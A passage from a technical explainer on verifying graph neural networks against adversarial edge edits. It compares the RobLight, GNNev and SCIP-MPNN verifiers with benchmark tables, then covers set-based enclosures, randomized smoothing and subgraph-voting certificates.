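2. Otherwise, propagate the bounds. If they prove robustness, close the case.
3. Otherwise, pick an unknown pair and create two new cases. In one the pair keeps its original state. In the other the adversary edits it, which uses up one unit of the total budget.

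A case with no unknown pairs or no remaining budget contains only one graph, so step 1 decides it. The procedure therefore always ends with the right answer. In the worst case, it calls the test 2^(|F|+1) − 1 times and reaches 2^|F| leaves, where F is the set of fragile edges. With a total budget of k, each leaf corresponds to a different set of at most k edits, so there are never more leaves than edit sets that trial and error would have to check.

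In the Subset Sum example, the verifier closes a case as soon as the range of s no longer includes zero. The table shows the half of the search in which the adversary leaves out the edge from 12.

| Settled so far | Range of s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 out | −14 to 2 | split |
| 12 out, 8 out | −14 to −6 | robust |
| 12 out, 8 in | −6 to 2 | split |
| 12 out, 8 in, 5 out | −6 to −3 | robust |
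| 12 out, 8 in, 5 in | −1 to 2 | split |
| 12 out, 8 in, 5 in, 3 out | −1 | robust |
| 12 out, 8 in, 5 in, 3 in | 2 | robust |

The other half also takes seven calls, so the total is 15 including the starting case, compared with 31 for the complete tree. Settling the edges from the smallest feature to the largest (3, 5, 8, 12) instead takes 27 calls, because the small features hardly narrow the range.

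RobLight picks the unknown edges closest to the target first, since they usually affect its scores most. It tries the edited case before the unedited one because editing leaves less budget for the rest of the search and is more likely to reveal an attack. If a node has used up its own budget, its remaining unknown edges must keep their original state, so RobLight settles them at once. After each split, it recomputes only the bounds that the edge can affect.

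### Leaving the search to a solver

SCIP-MPNN instead encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and solves it with SCIP, an open-source solver. The program has a binary variable for each edge that may be present or absent. Linear constraints can express the product of this variable and a neighbour's value if the value has known bounds, using the same technique as in the integer program for PageRank.

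Each ReLU needs another binary variable, σ. If z is the input of the ReLU, x its output, and l and u are the bounds on z (with l negative and u positive), the constraints are

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le z - l(1-\sigma), \qquad x \le u\,\sigma.$$

The constraints force x to equal z if σ = 1, and to equal 0 if σ = 0. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose optimal value is a lower bound on the worst margin. If the bound is positive, the solver drops the case. Otherwise it picks a binary variable and solves two smaller programs, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1.

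The bounds l and u determine how far the fractional program's output can exceed the correct one. If z = 0, the correct output is 0, but a fractional σ allows any x up to −lu/(u − l). In the six-node example, the interval [−9, 9] allows x = 4.5, and the budget-aware interval [−4, 9] allows 2.8. If the solver has settled four of the edges and one edit remains, the interval is [−1, 4], which allows only 0.8.

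Hojny and colleagues tested two ways of using the budget. One computes the bounds once before the search, and the other recomputes them after every split. They ran the tests on classifiers of whole graphs, allowing both edge insertions and deletions, with the ENZYMES (proteins) and MUTAG (molecules) datasets.

| Bounds | ENZYMES solved, of 5,915 | Average time | MUTAG solved, of 1,589 | Average time |
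|---|---|---|---|---|
| no budget | 5,579 | 606 s | 1,575 | 680 s |
| computed once | 5,831 | 231 s | 1,589 | 196 s |
| recomputed | 5,817 | 246 s | 1,589 | 208 s |

Recomputing the bounds helped only on hard robust instances. On the 44 robust instances from MUTAG, it reduced the average time from 336 to 238 seconds. If an attack exists, tighter bounds can slow the solver down, because it only has to find one attack, not rule out every possible graph.

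GNNev uses the commercial solver Gurobi but builds the program backwards, one layer at a time. The first program describes only the last layer and represents the earlier layers by bounds. If no solution changes the label, the node is robust, because adding constraints can only remove solutions. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and solves again. The final program describes the whole network, so its answer is exact.

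GNNev can solve many nodes without building the full program. On Cora, with a two-layer network, it solved 780 of the 2,708 nodes within 0.1 seconds. With three layers and sum aggregation, building the program in stages reduced the average time from 9.21 to 7.84 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with deletions only. On Cora with a budget of ten, GNNev took 8.1 seconds on average and SCIP-MPNN took 13.9. GNNev's lead was less clear on CiteSeer, where it solved 3,295 nodes with a budget of 50 and SCIP-MPNN solved 3,305. SCIP-MPNN ran with Gurobi instead of SCIP in these tests. Lu and colleagues avoided Gurobi because it can wrongly report that a program has no solution, which would make an attackable node look robust.

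### Four layers, deletions only

Lu and colleagues compared all three tools on networks with four layers and 32 hidden units. The adversary could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges in the whole graph, and the same limit applied to the incoming edges at each node. Each tool had 300 seconds and one processor thread per instance. An instance is one node with one of these four limits, so Cora's 2,708 papers give 10,832 instances.

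The table shows how many instances on Cora each tool solved. SCIP-MPNN supports only sum aggregation and checks the predicted class against one fixed other class instead of all other classes, so the first row gives a separate comparison on that easier problem.

| Network | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum, one rival | 10,812 | 7,509 | 8,912 |
| sum, all rivals | 10,826 | 8,122 | – |
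| max, all rivals | 10,813 | 7,092 | – |
| mean, all rivals | 10,832 | 7,473 | – |

For sum aggregation with all rivals, RobLight took an average of 0.22 seconds and GNNev took 23 seconds. With max aggregation, the averages were 0.36 and 94 seconds. These averages include only the instances each tool solved, so they understate the difference. CiteSeer was easier for GNNev, which solved 12,367 of the 13,248 instances with sum, while RobLight solved 13,228.

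RobLight failed to solve only six instances with sum aggregation on Cora, all with a budget of ten. GNNev's results depended much less on the budget. It solved 2,289 nodes with a budget of one, about 1,900 with budgets of two and five, and 2,000 with a budget of ten. This suggests that the size of the program was a bigger problem for GNNev than the number of possible attacks.

The two tools that rely on integer programming tend to be faster on robust nodes than on non-robust ones. RobLight is faster on non-robust nodes, because its search often finds an attack early. On Cora, with sum aggregation and a budget of ten, RobLight took an average of 1.02 seconds to confirm that a node was robust and 0.06 seconds to find an attack. These averages cover only instances whose answer was the same for one rival class as for all of them.

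Exact verifiers should agree wherever they both finish, and comparing their totals partly checks this. With mean aggregation and a budget of one, RobLight and GNNev both found 53 non-robust nodes on Cornell and 56 on Texas, two of the smaller datasets. This suggests that RobLight's software does not contain the errors in the printed formulas.

SCIP-MPNN's totals don't match RobLight's. On Cora, with one rival and a budget of one, RobLight solved every node and classified 2,514 as robust, while SCIP-MPNN classified 2,541 as robust without finishing all of them. Their results must differ on at least 27 nodes. On Cornell, both tools solved all 183 nodes, but RobLight found 137 robust and SCIP-MPNN found 143. GNNev's count of non-robust nodes matches RobLight's on both datasets. Either SCIP-MPNN missed some attacks or it checked a slightly different condition.

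### How many deletions a label survives

RobLight can also compute a node's robustness radius, the largest number of edits its label is sure to survive. Lu and colleagues did this for four-layer networks with deletions only and a limit of 600 seconds per node. On Cora with sum aggregation, the results were:

| Result | Nodes |
|---|---|
| label survives any deletions | 1,447 |
| radius 0 | 580 |
| radius 1 | 349 |
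| radius 2 | 172 |
| radius 3 | 94 |
| radius 4 to 7 | 49 |
| not solved in time | 17 |

More than half the papers keep their label whichever edges the adversary deletes, while a fifth can lose it after a single deletion. The first group includes every paper with no incoming edges, because the network classifies these from their own features alone. The largest radius RobLight found for a node whose label an attack can change was 11, across all five datasets and all three kinds of aggregation.

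Small radii help the search because an attack with few edits is near the top of the search tree. They help less with robust nodes, where the verifier has to rule out every case.

### A smaller exponent

To measure how much of the tree RobLight explores, Lu and colleagues define an exploration ratio ρ by

$$\text{number of calls} = 2^{\rho\,(|F|+1)}.$$

A complete search has a ratio close to 1. In the Subset Sum example, the two orders give ratios of 0.78 with 15 calls and 0.95 with 27. For four-layer networks with a budget of ten, the average ratio ranged from 0.27 (Cora with mean) to 0.49 (Texas with max). It reached 0.50 when RobLight did not pick the edges nearest to the target first.

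Here, F must mean the fragile edges near the target, because if F included all 5,429 edges of Cora, even a ratio of 0.29 would give about 2^1,575 calls.

A ratio of 0.29, the average for sum on Cora, means that each extra fragile edge multiplies the number of calls by 1.22 instead of 2. At 0.49 the factor is 1.40. The growth is still exponential, but RobLight can handle more fragile edges in the same time. One call took about 0.005 milliseconds on Cora with sum, so 300 seconds allow 60 million calls, enough for roughly 88 edges. On Texas with max, where a call took 0.035 milliseconds, the same calculation gives 46 edges. Ten times as much time would add only eleven or twelve edges on Cora and about seven on Texas.

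These estimates are rough because individual nodes can differ greatly from the average. The averages also cover only instances that RobLight could solve with all its optimisations switched off, which probably excludes the hardest ones.

Together, the optimisations cut the average running time on Cora with sum aggregation from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds, although the ratio fell only from 0.34 to 0.29. Much of the gain came from faster calls, which took about a fortieth of the time. Budget-aware bounds hardly helped, possibly because the budget of ten in this test rarely restricts a paper with two incoming edges.

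Even so, Lu and colleagues call the scalability of exact verification "still extremely limited" and say they know of no tool with exact results beyond four layers and 32 hidden units.

### Insertions

The four-layer comparison allowed only deletions. With insertions, Cora has up to 7.3 million fragile edges. GNNev supports insertions, but Liu and colleagues tested them only on small candidate sets, choosing one missing incoming edge at random for each node. The adversary could insert any of these edges within the budget.

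With this restriction, GNNev solved every task on Cora, Amazon and Yelp within 300 seconds, for three-layer networks and all three kinds of aggregation. On CiteSeer with max aggregation, it left 2, 78 and 152 tasks unsolved for budgets of 1, 5 and 10. Liu and colleagues explain that insertions were easier than deletions in this test because each task involved fewer fragile edges, and warn that a large set of such edges would slow GNNev considerably.

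The results for Amazon and Yelp also come from selected nodes. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each dataset, all with between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. Amazon has 351,216 edges among 11,944 nodes, an average of 29 incoming edges per node, so the 200-node limit may exclude many well-connected nodes.

RobLight's tests with insertions covered every possible pair of nodes, but only in small graphs, which average 18 nodes in MUTAG and 33 in ENZYMES. The networks had four layers and classified whole graphs, and the tests allowed at most five edits in total. With sum aggregation and only one rival class to check, RobLight solved all 1,128 instances from MUTAG and 3,385 of 3,600 from ENZYMES. SCIP-MPNN solved 478 from MUTAG and 672 from ENZYMES.

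Only 58 of the 1,128 MUTAG instances were robust. For each of the other 1,070, RobLight needed to find only one attack, which is the task it does best. Its high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it could prove robustness against insertions in a larger graph.

### Tests that avoid the exponential search

When an exact answer takes too long, a one-sided test is an option. Bound propagation without splitting takes the least computation. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) replaces the intervals with more detailed sets. Other methods change the classifier so that its robustness is easier to prove. The table compares the computation these methods need for h fragile edges and L layers, with one prediction as the unit.

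| Test | Model it certifies | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| bound propagation | the original network | 2 |
| set-based enclosure | the original GCN | up to the order of h^(3L) |
| randomized smoothing | a majority label over random graphs | tens of thousands |
| vote over T subgraphs | the vote | T |

Ladner and colleagues treat each uncertain edge as having a weight between 0 and 1, written as (1 + β)/2 for some β between −1 and 1. Their method represents each number in the network as a polynomial in these βs plus an error term, whereas intervals would record only its lowest and highest values. In the earlier example, both entries of the aggregate are (1 + β)/2, so their difference is exactly 0.

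The method has to approximate the ReLU and the degree factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a GCN, since neither is a polynomial. A straight line can approximate the degree factor to within 0.005 if $d$ varies only between 2 and 3, but if $d$ ranges from 1 to 50, even the best line is off by as much as 0.26. The results are therefore much looser for nodes with many uncertain edges.

The enclosure must contain the network's output for all 2^h graphs, however many edits they involve. If it shows that the label cannot change, the label is safe for every budget, but this condition is stricter than necessary when the adversary can change only one or two edges.

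The running time is polynomial in h but exponential in the number of layers L. The number of polynomial terms is at most on the order of h^(3L), and each term has a coefficient for every entry of every node's vector, so processing one term takes roughly as long as one prediction. Ignoring constants, h⁶ (two layers) is smaller than 2^h only from 30 edges on, and h⁹ (three layers) only from 52. Merging terms reduces their number but loosens the enclosure.

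### Smoothing and voting

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's label with the one it gives most often on random copies of the graph. A simple version, derived here, keeps each edge with probability q in every copy and drops the others. Suppose the adversary makes k edits. With probability (1 − q)^k, the copy contains none of the edited edges, and it then looks the same before and after the attack. No label's probability can therefore change by more than 1 − (1 − q)^k. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, the majority label is safe whenever

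$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1-(1-q)^k\right).$$

For q = 0.1 and three edits, the difference must exceed 0.54. With seven edits the threshold is above 1, so this formula can't certify any prediction. With q = 0.5 it can't certify a prediction against even one edit. The guarantee requires copies that are missing most of their edges, which can make the predictions less accurate. More refined versions have a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

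The verifier has to estimate p₁ and p₂ by sampling. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it takes about 38,000 predictions to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. This number does not depend on the budget or the size of F, and the verifier can use the same samples for every node in the graph. But a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which is why Liu and colleagues do not compare their results directly with smoothing.

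Voting removes this uncertainty. AGNNCert and PGNNCert, both from 2025, vote over subgraphs, as XGNNCert does for explanations. In the simplest form, the classifier labels the target once for each of the T hash groups, using only that group's edges. An edit can again change only one vote, so overturning a lead of g votes takes at least g/2 edits.

This takes T predictions regardless of how many edges are fragile, and it allows the adversary to insert edges anywhere. If the hash depends only on the edge's source, all edits to one node's outgoing edges affect the same vote. The guarantee then depends on how many nodes the adversary controls instead of how many edges it changes.

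However, each vote uses very little of the graph. With T = 50, a unanimous vote on Cora would withstand 24 edits, but each subgraph would contain only about 109 of the 5,429 citations. The average paper would have 0.04 incoming edges, so most votes would depend only on the paper's own words. A label that ignores the graph is easy to certify against edge edits, but it loses the information that a graph neural network is meant to use.
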